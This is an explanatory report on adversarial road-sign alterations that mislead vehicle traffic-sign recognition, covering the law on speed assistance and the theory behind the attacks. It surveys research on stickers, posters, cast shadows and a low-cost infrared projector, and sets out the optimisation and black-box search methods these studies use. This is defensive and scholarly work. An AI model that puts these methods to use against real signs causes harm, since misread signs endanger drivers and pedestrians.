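# Altered Road Signs That Mislead Traffic-Sign Recognition, and What the Law Makes of Them

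## How a car reads a road sign, and why the reading matters in law

Traffic-sign recognition is software that finds road signs in a vehicle's camera images and labels each one, for example as "stop" or "speed limit 50". It can fail on signs that people read easily. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues stuck a few black and white stickers on a real stop sign. A person still reads "stop" and probably takes the stickers for graffiti, but a research model classified the sign as "Speed Limit 45". The stickers are called a perturbation, and the altered sign is called an adversarial example. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed to make a model get it wrong, usually while people still get it right.

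Cars with this kind of software are common. For *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) checked the websites and manuals of the fifteen best-selling car brands in the United States and found that at least thirteen fit a windscreen camera for reading signs. In the European Union, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) sets out what a car must do with the signs it reads as part of intelligent speed assistance, which works out the speed limit from signs and maps and warns the driver or slows the car.

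### From the camera frame to the dashboard

When a car approaches a 50 km/h sign, the sign fills only a small patch of the camera's frame. A model called a detector searches the whole frame, draws boxes round objects and labels each box. *Seeing isn't Believing* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) describes the two usual designs. Faster R-CNN first proposes regions that may hold an object, then assigns a category to each region. YOLO predicts boxes and labels together in a single pass, which makes it quicker. Both designs score each candidate box. YOLO's scores are a confidence that the box holds an object and a probability for every possible label. The software reports a sign only if its scores meet set thresholds, so one low score can remove the sign from the output.

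A car can conclude little from a single frame, because the sign looks larger and its angle changes as the car approaches. Eykholt and colleagues assumed that a vehicle would classify every tenth frame or so and take a majority vote. Software can also track an object from frame to frame, which typically keeps a detection for less than three seconds. Wang and colleagues found that some cars on sale remember a detected sign until they have passed its position, however long that takes. The researchers call this design spatial memorization.

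The car may also use a map, if it has one. According to Mazda's manual page *Traffic Sign Display Indication*, the car shows the speed limit stored in the navigation system if the camera recognises no speed limit sign. The European rules also allow both inputs, but under a recital printed in the Official Journal of the European Union (2021), a real sign with a number on it should always take precedence over any other information in the vehicle. This makes sense for roadworks, where the map is out of date and the temporary sign is right. But it also means that a map protects better against a missed sign than a misread one. If the camera reads a "50" sign as "80", a system that follows this ranking will use 80 instead of the correct limit in its map. Other sensors can't help much either. LiDAR, which measures distance with laser light, can correct many camera errors, but only the camera can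 read a sign, as Pavlitska, Lambing and Zöllner (2023) point out in *Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Recognition*.

How a car responds depends on the sign. A stop sign is useful only if the car responds before reaching it, but a new speed limit begins at the sign, so the cars that Wang and colleagues tested displayed it only as they passed. The European regulation requires the car to determine the limit no later than two seconds after passing the sign, by which time a car at 50 km/h has travelled another 28 metres. The manufacturer can have the vehicle either warn a speeding driver or hold the speed down itself. The warning may be, for example, a flashing light followed, after three to six seconds of speeding, by a sound or a vibrating pedal. To hold the speed down, the vehicle cuts engine power and, if it is a car or van, can also brake at no more than 3 metres per second squared. The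 driver can override this speed control by pressing the accelerator harder.

All of that is driver assistance, which helps a human who remains responsible for the driving. Honda's *Traffic Sign Recognition System* page describes a feature that "reminds" the driver of signs, and tells drivers not to rely on it too much. In automated driving, the system drives without a human driver, as in a robotaxi. If a driver-assistance system mislabels a sign, the driver may notice that the dashboard is wrong, whereas in an automated car the wrong label can feed directly into the decision to brake or keep going.

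### Classifiers and detectors

The model that output "Speed Limit 45" was a classifier, not a detector. A classifier assigns one label to an image already cropped to the object, and Eykholt and colleagues cropped the pictures by hand. This affects what the experiment can show about cars. Within months, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) objected in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* that labeling close-ups of road signs is useful only as part of a system that finds the signs first.

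Lu and colleagues argue that detectors place boxes badly. Evaluators score a box by dividing the area it shares with the true box by the total area the two cover, and they commonly accept a score of 0.5. A box of the right size that sits a third of its width too far to one side scores exactly 0.5, so it counts as correct although it cuts off a third of the sign. A sticker pattern tuned to neatly cropped images has to work despite that shift, as well as changes in distance, angle and light. An attacker also has more pixels to overcome, because each prediction in the version of YOLO they discuss draws on at least 64 by 64 pixels, while the sticker experiment's classifiers worked on images of 32 by 32.

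When Lu and colleagues ran two standard detectors on the altered stop signs, both found them about as well as ordinary ones. Lu and colleagues did not claim that detectors were immune, and a year later *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018), from the research group that made the stickers, and Zhao and colleagues both reported physical alterations that fooled detectors. Fooling a classifier is still weak evidence that an alteration will fool a detector, and even fooling a detector doesn't show what happens after tracking, map comparison and the other later steps.

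Most of the research concerns classifiers, and Pavlitska and colleagues found that studies of them still focused on two collections of labelled images. LISA contains US signs in 47 classes. GTSRB, the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, has 43 classes, and its pictures are already cropped, some to as small as 15 by 15 pixels. Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving*, count 7,855 examples in LISA and 51,839 in GTSRB; their own new collection, TS-1M, has over a million images in 454 categories. The labels "US" and "German" can mislead. Eykholt and colleagues kept only the 17 most common LISA signs, so their US classifier had to choose one of those 17 for any picture. They also had no German stop signs for their physical tests, so they replaced the stop signs in GTSRB with American ones.

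### Ordinary errors and deliberate ones

Sign-reading software makes many mistakes even when no one has tampered with a sign. Volvo Cars' *Limitations of Road Sign Information* lists faded, rotated, damaged and snow-covered signs, signs on bends, and maps with wrong or missing limits. Nissan's 2025 manual for the Juke warns that the system may display a sign where there is none, and mentions problems when overtaking buses or trucks that carry speed stickers. Current research models make mistakes too. On sign images smaller than 30 by 30 pixels, the best of the nineteen models that Zhao, Qi and colleagues tested got 93.1% right and mislabeled about one in fifteen.

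Unlike snow on a sign, an adversarial example is designed to make a model err. The US standards institute, in NIST (2025), treats plain inaccuracy separately from attacks and describes an adversarial example as an input close to the original that changes the model's prediction to what the attacker wants. An attacker typically searches, often by computer, for a pattern that causes a particular model to err, and can then put it on a sign where the error will do harm.

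An ordinary misreading can look the same as one caused by an attack. A car that mistakes the speed sticker on a truck for a road sign, for example, may do just what an attacker would want. Researchers tell the two apart by checking whether the model can read the clean, unaltered sign. Eykholt and colleagues defined their attack success rate as the share of images that the model gave the attacker's chosen label, and counted only images for which the model had read the clean sign correctly from the same distance and angle. This excluded errors that the model also made without the stickers. Researchers can always make this comparison in a laboratory, but a crash investigator may have only the altered sign.

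The alterations fall into a few kinds according to their effect:

- A hiding attack makes the system miss a real sign. Someone covers a stop sign with a printed poster that still looks like a stop sign, and the detector reports nothing there.
- An appearing attack makes the system report a sign that is not there. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* describes stickers that people would ignore as inconspicuous and that a detector takes for a stop sign.
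- Targeted misclassification makes the system read one particular wrong sign, as when a stop sign becomes "Speed Limit 45". If the attacker is content with any wrong label, the attack is untargeted.

Hiding a stop sign from the car may have much the same effect as making the car misclassify it, since in both cases the car has no reason to stop. The effects can differ considerably for a speed limit sign, because the car may also get the limit from a map.

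How much the attacker knows also matters. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the inner workings of the model, as Eykholt and colleagues did with the two classifiers they had built themselves. They defended this by suggesting that an attacker could reverse-engineer a close copy of a real vehicle's model. Seven years later, Wang and colleagues were more sceptical, because commercial systems are closed and they knew of no generally effective way to reconstruct them. In a black-box attack, the attacker doesn't know these workings, which is usually the position of someone who wants to fool a car bought from a dealer. The natural method is then to design the stickers on a freely available model and hope that they also work on the car. This does happen, and is called transfer, but an attacker can't count on it. White-box results are therefore best read as a worst case, which is also NIST's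 reason for studying them.

### A sign states a rule

Most of what a car's camera looks for is physical, so if the software misses a pedestrian or misjudges the gap to the car in front, it has made an error about the physical world. A road sign is also a physical object, but it matters to drivers mainly because of the rule it conveys. The 1968 Convention on Road Signs and Signals, in the English text published by the Latvian gazette Latvijas Vēstnesis, has separate classes for priority signs, "prohibitory or restrictive" signs and "mandatory" signs, as well as others, such as danger warnings, that mainly inform. A driver who passes a 50 sign has a duty not to exceed 50, and a driver on a side road relies on others to keep that duty when deciding whether to pull out.

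When a car reads a road sign, it determines which sign stands at that spot, and a legal duty depends on that fact. This report uses the term "machine fact-finding" for a machine's determination of a fact on which a legal duty or decision depends. If the car misreads the sign, it also gets wrong what the law requires at that spot.

The European regulation defines the "applicable speed limit" as the maximum legal speed for the road and the category of vehicle, and the "perceived speed limit" as the value the system has obtained for that limit. The warning and the speed control both use the perceived limit, but the driver must obey the applicable one. A few stickers that leave a sign legible to people presumably change the perceived limit without changing the driver's legal duty. If the perceived limit is too low, the car warns the driver or slows down unnecessarily. If it is too high, the car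 gives no warning when the driver exceeds the legal limit but stays below the perceived one.

The regulation allows some of this gap. To gain approval, a system must determine the correct speed limit for at least 90% of the distance in a real-world driving test, and for at least 80% on each of three types of road. The requirement excludes signs with significant damage, including "vandalism", that materially affects their visual properties. It is arguable whether a small sticker does so, because the sign looks much the same to a human inspector but the model may classify it as a different sign. Even a system that reads a sign correctly may get the limit wrong, because the legal limit can depend on the weather, the time of day or whether the car is towing a trailer, and the regulation lets the system assume the most common case.

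The car must also show the driver when it has no perceived limit, and it must put a question mark beside any assumed limit it displays. This is a sensible way to show uncertainty, but it is unlikely to help against targeted misclassification, where the system does detect a limit but the wrong one.

The regulation relies on the driver to deal with the remaining errors. The user instructions must explain that the system's indications do not affect the actual speed limit and that the driver remains ultimately responsible for complying with it. This works as long as somebody in the car is watching the signs. But the regulation also allows speed assistance to switch itself off, without any signal to the driver, while an automated system controls the speed. The car's speed then depends on what that system takes the limit to be, and it becomes much harder to determine who is responsible for a mistake.

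## Theory: why a small change can flip the answer

A few stickers can change the label a classifier gives a stop sign while leaving most of the sign unchanged. This is possible because the label depends on a calculation over all the pixels together. A classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel (or three if the picture is in colour), and computes a score for every label it has learned. A function called softmax usually turns the scores into probabilities. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) defines the predicted label as the one with the highest probability.

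A linear classifier, the simplest kind, computes each score by multiplying every pixel by a fixed number, called its weight, and adding up the results. A neural network chains many layers of such weighted sums, with a simple non-linear step between layers, such as replacing every negative number with zero.

Engineers train a model by running labelled pictures through it and computing a loss, a number that is large when the output is far from the correct label. They also compute the gradient, which is how the loss would change if they raised each weight slightly, and adjust the weights to lower the loss. An attacker can use the same calculation to alter the picture instead of the weights, by working out how the loss would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. For targeted misclassification, the attacker measures the loss against the desired wrong label, say "Speed Limit 45", and changes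 the pixels to make it as small as possible. Computing this gradient exactly requires the model's weights, so an attack that does this is a white-box attack.

### A toy example

Suppose a linear classifier chooses only between "stop" and "speed limit". Each picture has 1,000 pixels with values from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and each pixel has a weight of either 0.01 or -0.01. A score above zero means "stop" and a score below zero "speed limit". A clean picture of a stop sign scores +1.0.

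An attacker darkens every pixel with a positive weight by 0.15 and brightens every pixel with a negative weight by 0.15. If every pixel has room to change that much, each change lowers the score by 0.15 × 0.01 = 0.0015, which is negligible next to 1.0. Together, the 1,000 changes lower the score by 1.5, to -0.5, and the label becomes "speed limit".

The attack depends on coordinating the changes across pixels. If the attacker tossed a coin to decide whether to brighten or darken each pixel, most of the effects would cancel, and the score would typically move by only about 0.05. This is why a classifier can classify a grainy picture correctly and still misclassify an altered one that looks cleaner.

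*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the general formula. If the attacker may change each of n pixels by at most ε, and the weights have an average size of m, the score can move by up to ε × m × n, so the more pixels there are, the less each has to change. With 10,000 pixels of the same weight and the same clean score, a shift of 0.015 would have the same effect as the earlier shift of 0.15, and 0.015 is only about four of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image. Goodfellow and colleagues altered a photograph of a panda by roughly the smallest step that such an image can store, and a large image classifier labelled it "gibbon".

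An attacker who can only use a sticker has a much harder task. Suppose the sticker covers 100 of the 1,000 pixels. Even if the attacker could turn each of them from fully black to fully white, or the reverse, the score would fall by 100 × 0.01 × 1 = 1.0, which only brings it to zero. Most real pixels start somewhere between black and white, so they can't change even that much. A sticker therefore needs strong contrast to make up for its small area, which is one reason the stickers in physical experiments are plainly visible. Another reason, which Eykholt and colleagues point out, is that a camera's sensor may not register a very faint change.

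The sticker's position also matters. If the 100 covered pixels have weights of 0.03 instead of 0.01, changing each by 0.5 lowers the score by 100 × 0.03 × 0.5 = 1.5, and the label flips again. Eykholt and colleagues similarly found that moving the altered region changed how well the attack worked. They suggested that an object has strong and weak areas for the classifier.

In a neural network, each pixel's influence depends on the other pixels, so its weight is not fixed. The gradient gives the weights only for small changes to the current picture. An attacker can therefore take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each.

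### From one picture to a sign on a street

So far the attacker has edited a single digital picture. A pattern on a real sign has to work in every picture that a camera takes on the way past. Eykholt and colleagues designed a method for this, Robust Physical Perturbations or RP2, which searches for the pattern that makes a certain total as small as possible. They started from a total for one picture:

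λ‖δ‖ + J(f(x + δ), target)

Here x is the picture, δ is the change, and f(x + δ) is the model's output for the altered picture. J is the loss, which is small when that output is close to the target label. The size of the change, ‖δ‖, is penalised because the search could otherwise repaint the whole picture, and λ sets the weight of that penalty. A high λ tends to produce faint changes that may not fool the model, while a low λ tends to produce changes that work but are conspicuous.

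This total allows changes anywhere in the picture, including the sky and trees behind the sign, which an attacker can't repaint and which change as the car moves. Eykholt and colleagues therefore added a mask, M, a grid of ones and zeros the same size as the picture. Multiplying δ by M removes the change wherever the mask is zero, so the pattern stays on the sign.

The mask also disguises the change, because the researchers shaped it to resemble graffiti. No term in the total measures whether a passer-by would become suspicious. The size penalty is a poor substitute, since it compares pixels and not what people see. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, give the example of shifting a whole image sideways by one pixel. People would barely notice the shift, but for most images it is a large change by the usual measures of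 size.

A printer can't reproduce every colour that a computer can specify, so RP2 also includes a penalty for colours that are hard to print, taken from earlier research on fooling face recognition. For each colour in the pattern, the program computes its distance from every printable colour and multiplies these distances together. The product is zero if the colour is printable, because one of the distances is then zero. The penalty is the sum of these products.

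The last change to the total deals with viewing conditions. Instead of one picture x, RP2 uses many pictures of the sign, x₁, x₂ and so on, and averages the loss over them:

λ‖M·δ‖ + print penalty + average of J(f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ)), target)

Tᵢ fits the pattern to each picture, so if the sign appears rotated, Tᵢ rotates the pattern with it. There is still only one δ, because a printed sticker can't change as the car approaches.

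To see the effect of averaging in the toy classifier, suppose pattern A gives a "stop" score of -0.9 from nearby but +0.6 from far away, while pattern B gives -0.2 from both distances. An attacker who searched with only the nearby picture would choose A, which fails from far away. Averaged over the two distances, A scores -0.15 and B scores -0.2, so the attacker would choose B, which works from both. But a good average doesn't guarantee success in every view. One of the real sticker designs fooled a classifier head-on from 10 and 15 feet but failed from the same distances at an angle of 15 degrees.

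The average is also only as reliable as the pictures used to compute it. Eykholt and colleagues combined photographs taken at different distances and angles and in different light with artificial variations in cropping, brightness and shape. They argued that artificial variations alone, which another group was using at the time, could miss physical effects. Still, a low total shows only that the pattern fools this model, f, in pictures similar to those the researchers used.

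### Why neural networks have this weakness

The arithmetic in the toy example shows that a linear classifier with enough pixels is easy to fool. Sign classifiers, however, are neural networks, and researchers still don't agree on why small changes fool them. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, found no consensus on the basic mechanism, and Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, still called the question open.

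Goodfellow and colleagues argued that small changes can fool a network because it behaves almost linearly. Engineers build networks from nearly linear parts because such networks are easier to train, so a network should respond to many small coordinated changes much as the toy classifier does. Earlier speculation had blamed extreme non-linearity, which might make a network's output so irregular that small pockets of error lay scattered among the correct answers.

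If that is right, even a crude attack should work. Goodfellow and colleagues computed the gradient once and shifted every pixel by the same amount, in whichever direction increased the network's error. On pictures of handwritten digits, they used a shift of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, which left the digits easy for people to read. One neural network then got 89.4% of them wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. Adding random noise during training barely helped, as the coin-toss calculation would suggest.

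The linear explanation also accounts for transfer. If the direction of the change matters more than its exact form, a change designed for one model should also mislead any other model that has learned similar weights. Goodfellow and colleagues compared a deep network with a much simpler, nearly linear classifier. When both misread an altered digit, the two models chose the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. The researchers acknowledged that linearity didn't explain every shared mistake.

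Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) later tested the assumption directly in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*. Many networks consist entirely of linear pieces joined at bends, and the paper shows how to compute exactly where the bends lie along any straight line between two pictures. If attacks succeed because networks are especially linear in the harmful direction, there should be few bends in that direction. Sotoudeh and Thakur found more non-linearity in the direction of the attack than in random directions. This undermines the claim that near-linearity makes harmful directions special, but it does not refute the simpler point that many small effects can add up, because they can also add up across a few bends.

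Neither argument explains why the harmful changes look like meaningless noise to people. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed that the changes contain patterns that the model uses to classify pictures but that people don't recognise. A feature here is any quantity computed from a picture. It is useful if it correlates with the correct label, and robust if it still does so after the worst small change an attacker may make. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so if a faint texture predicted "stop" as well as the octagon does, training would not favour the octagon.

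Their main experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as dogs and ships. The researchers altered each training picture slightly so that an existing model gave it a wrong label, then stored it under that label. For example, they labelled a picture of a dog "cat" if the model classified the altered version as a cat, although people would still see a dog. They trained a new model on these pictures and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones. It classified 63.3% correctly, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for a normally trained model.

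Some visible dog-like or cat-like features might still have matched the right labels. Ilyas and colleagues therefore ran a second version in which every class always received the same wrong label, so that anything visible would teach the model the wrong answer. The new model still got 43.7% right. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues repeated both versions in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) and got 62.0% on the first and 33.4% on the second. These results are evidence that the alterations are not just noise, because a model can't learn to recognise cats from noise.

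Unlike the linear account, this theory holds that alterations transfer because models trained on similar data tend to learn the same fragile features. Ilyas and colleagues found that the network designs that learned best from the mislabelled pictures were also most often fooled by alterations made for the original model.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, argued that a truly useful feature should help under different ways of training. They tested one method that used labels and three that did not, such as learning to fill in hidden parts of a picture. They scored each feature set by the accuracy it gave relative to ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures. In their worst cases, the robust set kept 79% of that accuracy and the non-robust set only 31%. Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are closer to shortcuts that suit one kind of training.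 Such shortcuts can still matter for road signs, because the sign classifiers in the sticker experiment learned from labelled pictures, the kind of training in which the shortcuts work.

Ilyas and colleagues had conceded that fragile features might not be the only cause. Crawford and colleagues measured how common other causes were. They trained four more copies of a network from different random starting points and checked whether alterations made for the original also affected the copies. An alteration that also affected the copies probably exploited something that all the networks had learned from the data. They called an alteration that hardly affected the copies an "adversarial bug", meaning a blind spot of one particular network. When they allowed each pixel to change by at most 3 of its 255 brightness steps, about 40% of the successful alterations had little effect on the copies. When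 they allowed 8 steps, only 0.2% did.

The bugs were also fragile. Crawford and colleagues made alterations that would fool one network but not its copies, then flipped, cropped, slightly rotated and recoloured the pictures. About 86% of the pictures returned to the correct label, while pictures with ordinary alterations kept the wrong label about 95% of the time. A sticker on a road sign makes a large change and has to keep working as the view changes, so the stickers that work probably rely mostly on shared features. This is an inference from small photographs of animals and vehicles, not a finding about signs.

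More recent work by Gorton and Lewis starts from superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has internal dimensions. Raising one feature then slightly raises or lowers others. This interference is normally small because few features are active at once, but an attacker can activate many of them in a coordinated way, much as in the toy example.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested this in small artificial networks. When a network had as many internal dimensions as classes, all 1,000 attempts to fool it failed. When it had fewer, attacks succeeded and closely followed the directions the researchers had calculated from the interference. Attack transfer between separately trained networks rose from 5% to 98% as the data forced them to arrange their features alike. In image classifiers,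 however, the predicted interference matched the attacks much less closely once the network had more room for its features, yet the attacks still worked. The researchers therefore claim that superposition is enough to cause the weakness, but not that it is always the cause.

Elimadi tried to connect superposition with the fragile features described by Ilyas and colleagues. A toy network with 30 robust and 70 non-robust features dropped exactly the 70 non-robust ones when trained on altered inputs. This result fits both theories, but Elimadi had made the non-robust features thirty times fainter than the robust ones, so it isn't very surprising that the network dropped them.

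### The limit of theory

These explanations overlap more than their titles suggest, and someone who wants to know whether a car is at risk needn't choose between them. Under any of them, we would expect misleading patterns to exist and sometimes transfer, but none gives the probability that a pattern designed on one model will fool the closed system in a particular car. That probability depends on how similarly the two models have learned, which an outsider usually can't check.

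The theory also concerns an attacker who faces rather artificial constraints. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real security threat in which the altered input had to be indistinguishable from the original, and found no compelling example. One case they examined was the stop sign. An attacker who wants cars to miss it can cover it with a bag or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle. The wind also blows signs over, so the designers of automated cars have to plan for missing signs anyway.

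This is a good argument against treating subtle stickers as the main danger at a junction, but a weaker one for dismissing them. People notice a fallen sign and can have it replaced, whereas a stickered sign that people still read as "stop" may stay up for months. Gilmer and colleagues accept that subtlety can sometimes strengthen an attack.

RP2 targets only a classifier, not the detector or later steps in a car, so it does not show how often such a sign would mislead a car. That frequency also depends on how many people alter signs this way, which cannot be inferred from any property of a neural network.

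## Experiments on research models with altered stop signs and speed signs

Eykholt and colleagues tested their designs in 2017 on two classifiers they had built. The classifier trained on US signs labelled 91% of its test images correctly, and the one trained on German signs labelled 95.7% correctly. The study is old for this field, but other researchers were still attacking the same US classifier design in 2025.

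In the laboratory, the researchers photographed each altered sign from fifteen positions, 5 to 40 feet away and at angles of up to 60 degrees. They used steep angles only at close range, and from 25 feet or more they always photographed the sign head-on. For the drive-by test, they fixed a smartphone to a car and began filming about 250 feet from the sign. They drove down a straight track at 0 to 20 mph until they had passed the sign. They took every tenth frame, cropped it to the sign by hand and ran the classifier on the result.

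The researchers either covered the stop sign with a full-size poster of a stop sign with a faint pattern, or added stickers resembling graffiti or abstract art. They wanted the US classifier to label the altered sign "Speed Limit 45". It did so in all fifteen photographs of the poster, all fifteen of the art-like stickers, and ten of the fifteen (66.7%) of the graffiti-like stickers. In the drive-by test, the poster succeeded in 100% of the sampled frames and the art-like stickers in 84.8%. Against the German-trained classifier, with "Speed Limit 80" as the target, the art-like stickers succeeded in 80% of the photographs and 87.5% of the drive-by frames.

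These percentages are imprecise because, with fifteen photographs, a single one changes the result by almost seven percentage points. Some successes were also narrow. At 5 feet and 45 degrees, the US classifier gave "Speed Limit 45" a probability of 0.37 and "Stop" 0.31. All five failures of the graffiti-like stickers were at 10 feet or closer, a distance that a car at 20 mph covers in about a third of a second. A car that first recognised the stop sign there could not stop in time, so these stickers may have been almost as dangerous as the other designs, despite having the lowest score.

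The attack worked better when the researchers cropped the images by hand. When they cropped at random, keeping most of the sign in the picture, the art-like stickers produced the target label about 70% of the time on the US classifier and 60% on the German-trained one. The classifiers still gave a wrong label, whether or not it was the target, in 90% and 100% of cases respectively. Random cropping therefore took away much of the attacker's control over which wrong label appeared, but it rarely led to the correct one.

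### The dispute over detectors

In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017), Lu, Sibai, Fabry and Forsyth tried to fool a detector with altered stop signs. They printed altered and unaltered versions, fixed them to a real stop sign and drove towards it several times. The detector rarely misread the altered prints. It also had to be closer to detect any printed sign, altered or not, than to detect the real one.

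Lu and colleagues later ran YOLO and Faster R-CNN on the sticker study's photographs and videos. The detectors recognized the altered signs so well that the researchers saw no need for a significance test. Eykholt's group then supplied the videos at full resolution, and YOLO did even better on those.

Lu and colleagues were puzzled that one pattern could keep producing the same error across a range of distances and angles, since a classifier that is accurate on ordinary pictures must make few errors overall. They thought the cropping explained it. Cropping closely around the sign and resizing every crop to the same small square makes a sign 40 feet away look much like one 10 feet away, only with less detail. The pattern then has to work across far less variation than it would on the road. A close crop also removes the sign's surroundings, which a detector processes along with the sign.

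The random-cropping result gives this explanation some support. But Lu and colleagues' test had a limitation too. The stickers had been optimised for a small sign classifier, not for YOLO or Faster R-CNN, so they were testing transfer between very different models. Their result is good evidence that those particular stickers would not mislead a car that used a standard detector, but it leaves open whether someone could design stickers that would. Lu and colleagues thought the most likely design was a pattern that fooled a detector only occasionally, from the right viewpoint.

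Eykholt's group replied in 2018 with *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, which describes patterns designed to fool the detector YOLO v2. YOLO v2 divides the picture into a 19-by-19 grid and predicts five boxes for each cell, or 1,805 boxes in all. To hide a stop sign, an attack has to keep the probability of "stop sign" below the reporting threshold in every box. The researchers therefore searched for a pattern that made the highest stop-sign probability in any box as low as possible.

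The researchers' first patterns failed as soon as the sign moved within the picture, probably because different cells of the detector's grid then processed it. They solved this by placing and rotating the sign at random while searching for a pattern. They also replaced the penalty on the size of the change with a penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels, because pixelated patterns stopped working at a distance.

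The researchers filmed a poster and a pair of rectangular stickers, starting 30 feet from the sign and continuing until it left the frame. They then ran the same kind of test on Faster R-CNN, a detector they had not designed the patterns for. The table gives the share of video frames in which each detector missed the stop sign.

| Alteration and place | YOLO v2 | Faster R-CNN (transfer) |
|---|---|---|
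| Poster, indoors | 85.6% | 85.9% |
| Stickers, indoors | 85.0% | 58.9% |
| Poster, outdoors | 72.5% | 40.2% |
| Stickers, outdoors | 63.5% | 18.9% |

This answers the claim that no one had fooled a detector with a physical sign. But the outdoor transfer results are weak, and even those success rates may be too high. The researchers counted every frame in which the detector missed the sign as a success, whereas the earlier classifier study excluded pictures in which the clean sign was also misclassified. Some of the poster's success could come from printing alone, because Lu and colleagues had found printed signs harder to detect. The version of Faster R-CNN used also reported a sign only when its confidence was at least 80%, and a high threshold makes signs easier to hide.

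The same paper describes an appearing attack, in which stickers cause a detector to report stop signs that aren't there. The researchers put several copies of a sticker on a cupboard and an office wall and filmed them from within 10 feet. YOLO v2 detected stop signs in 25% to 79% of the frames, depending on the video. The researchers called these results preliminary because they had spent much less time on this attack. They left tests with moving vehicles and complete driving systems to later work.

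### Shadows

An attacker who uses stickers has to reach the sign and leave evidence on it. In *Shadows can be Dangerous*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2022) used a triangular shadow instead. In 400 photographs, they found that shaded areas had on average 43% of the lightness of unshaded ones, with little change in colour. They could therefore simulate a shadow by darkening a triangle on the sign, so the attacker only had to choose where to place its three corners.

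The search needs the classifier's confidence scores but not its weights. A program tries a group of triangles, records the classifier's confidence in the correct label for each, and moves the group towards the triangles that lowered that confidence most. On digital test images, this fooled a US sign classifier 98.2% of the time, after about 90 tries on average, and a German one 90.5% of the time, after about 130. The researchers had removed pictures that were already dark or shaded. When they simulated a faint shadow that left 70% of the original lightness, the success rates fell to 72.7% and 66.7%.

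For the physical test, the researchers used cardboard to cast a shadow on a "Speed Limit 25" sign and filmed 220 frames while approaching it. The classifier misread every frame, choosing "Speed Limit 35" in 95.9% of them, so majority voting over the frames would not have corrected the error. But the researchers had again drawn the box around the sign by hand in every frame, so a detector might have made fewer errors.

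The attacker can't choose which wrong label the model gives, because a triangle allows too few patterns. In this case the error was only 10 mph. The method also needs a single strong light, although a flashlight in a dark stairwell worked about as well as the sun.

The shadow of a fixed object moves during the day, so Zhong and colleagues tested whether a piece of cardboard could make a classifier misread a sign at a chosen time. They simulated cardboard one metre in front of eight German speed limit signs, positioned so that its shadow would cause an error at 8:30 in the morning. On all eight signs, the error appeared around that time and lasted from dozens of seconds to several minutes. In one example, the classifier read a "30" sign correctly until 8:28, then as "80" for two minutes and as "20" for most of the next minute, before reading it correctly again. Someone who inspected the sign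 at noon would find nothing wrong with it. The researchers have shown this only in simulation, and it would not work on a cloudy morning.

Bright light, like shadow, can make a classifier misread a sign. Etim and Szefer (2025), in *Adversarial Universal Stickers*, describe earlier attacks in which researchers directed spots of sunlight or light from a flashlight onto signs.

### Infrared light

A video projector can put almost any pattern on a sign, but passing drivers can see it. Infrared light avoids this problem. *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues, 2026) explains that people see light up to a wavelength of about 760 nanometres, while typical camera sensors also respond to near-infrared light from 780 to 1,000 nanometres. The sensors record this light as red, purple or magenta. A filter in front of the sensor can block it, so the attack requires a car without one.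 *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues, 2025) argues that many cars lack this filter because it costs money and makes the camera worse in the dark.

Zimmer and colleagues built their projector for less than $50 from an infrared lamp and a sheet of transparent film. They printed small squares on the film with an ordinary printer. Where the squares block the infrared light, the camera records the sign's normal colours, and it records a reddish tint on the rest of the sign. A computer chooses where the squares go by changing some of them at random and keeping the change if it brings the classifier closer to the label the attacker wants. As with the shadows, the attacker needs the classifier's scores but not its weights.

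With the lamp two metres from the sign, the researchers drove a camera past at 10 and 30 km/h and classified the cropped frames. At 30 km/h, the classifier misread a speed limit sign as the attacker's chosen limit in 98.0% of frames when that limit was lower than the real one, and in 90.0% when it was higher. It read a stop sign as a speed limit in 84.5% of frames. A separate attack, meant to hide the sign from a detector, succeeded in 85.7%. The film gives the attacker a good deal of control over the label, unlike a shadow.

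Patterns designed for one classifier worked less reliably on others. In digital tests of four classifiers, where any wrong label counted as success, the patterns worked more than 95% of the time on the classifier they were designed for but between 56% and 77% of the time on the others. The tests simulated near-darkness at 10 lux (a measure of the light falling on a surface), conditions that suit an infrared lamp.

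Daylight is a more serious obstacle. The physical tests took place at about 1,000 lux, and the researchers reported clear patterns at up to 1,100. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured about 7,000 lux on a cloudy day and 18,000 on a sunny one in a different outdoor experiment, described in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*. The $50 lamp has therefore worked in light that is dim for outdoors, and working in ordinary daylight would presumably take a much stronger lamp.

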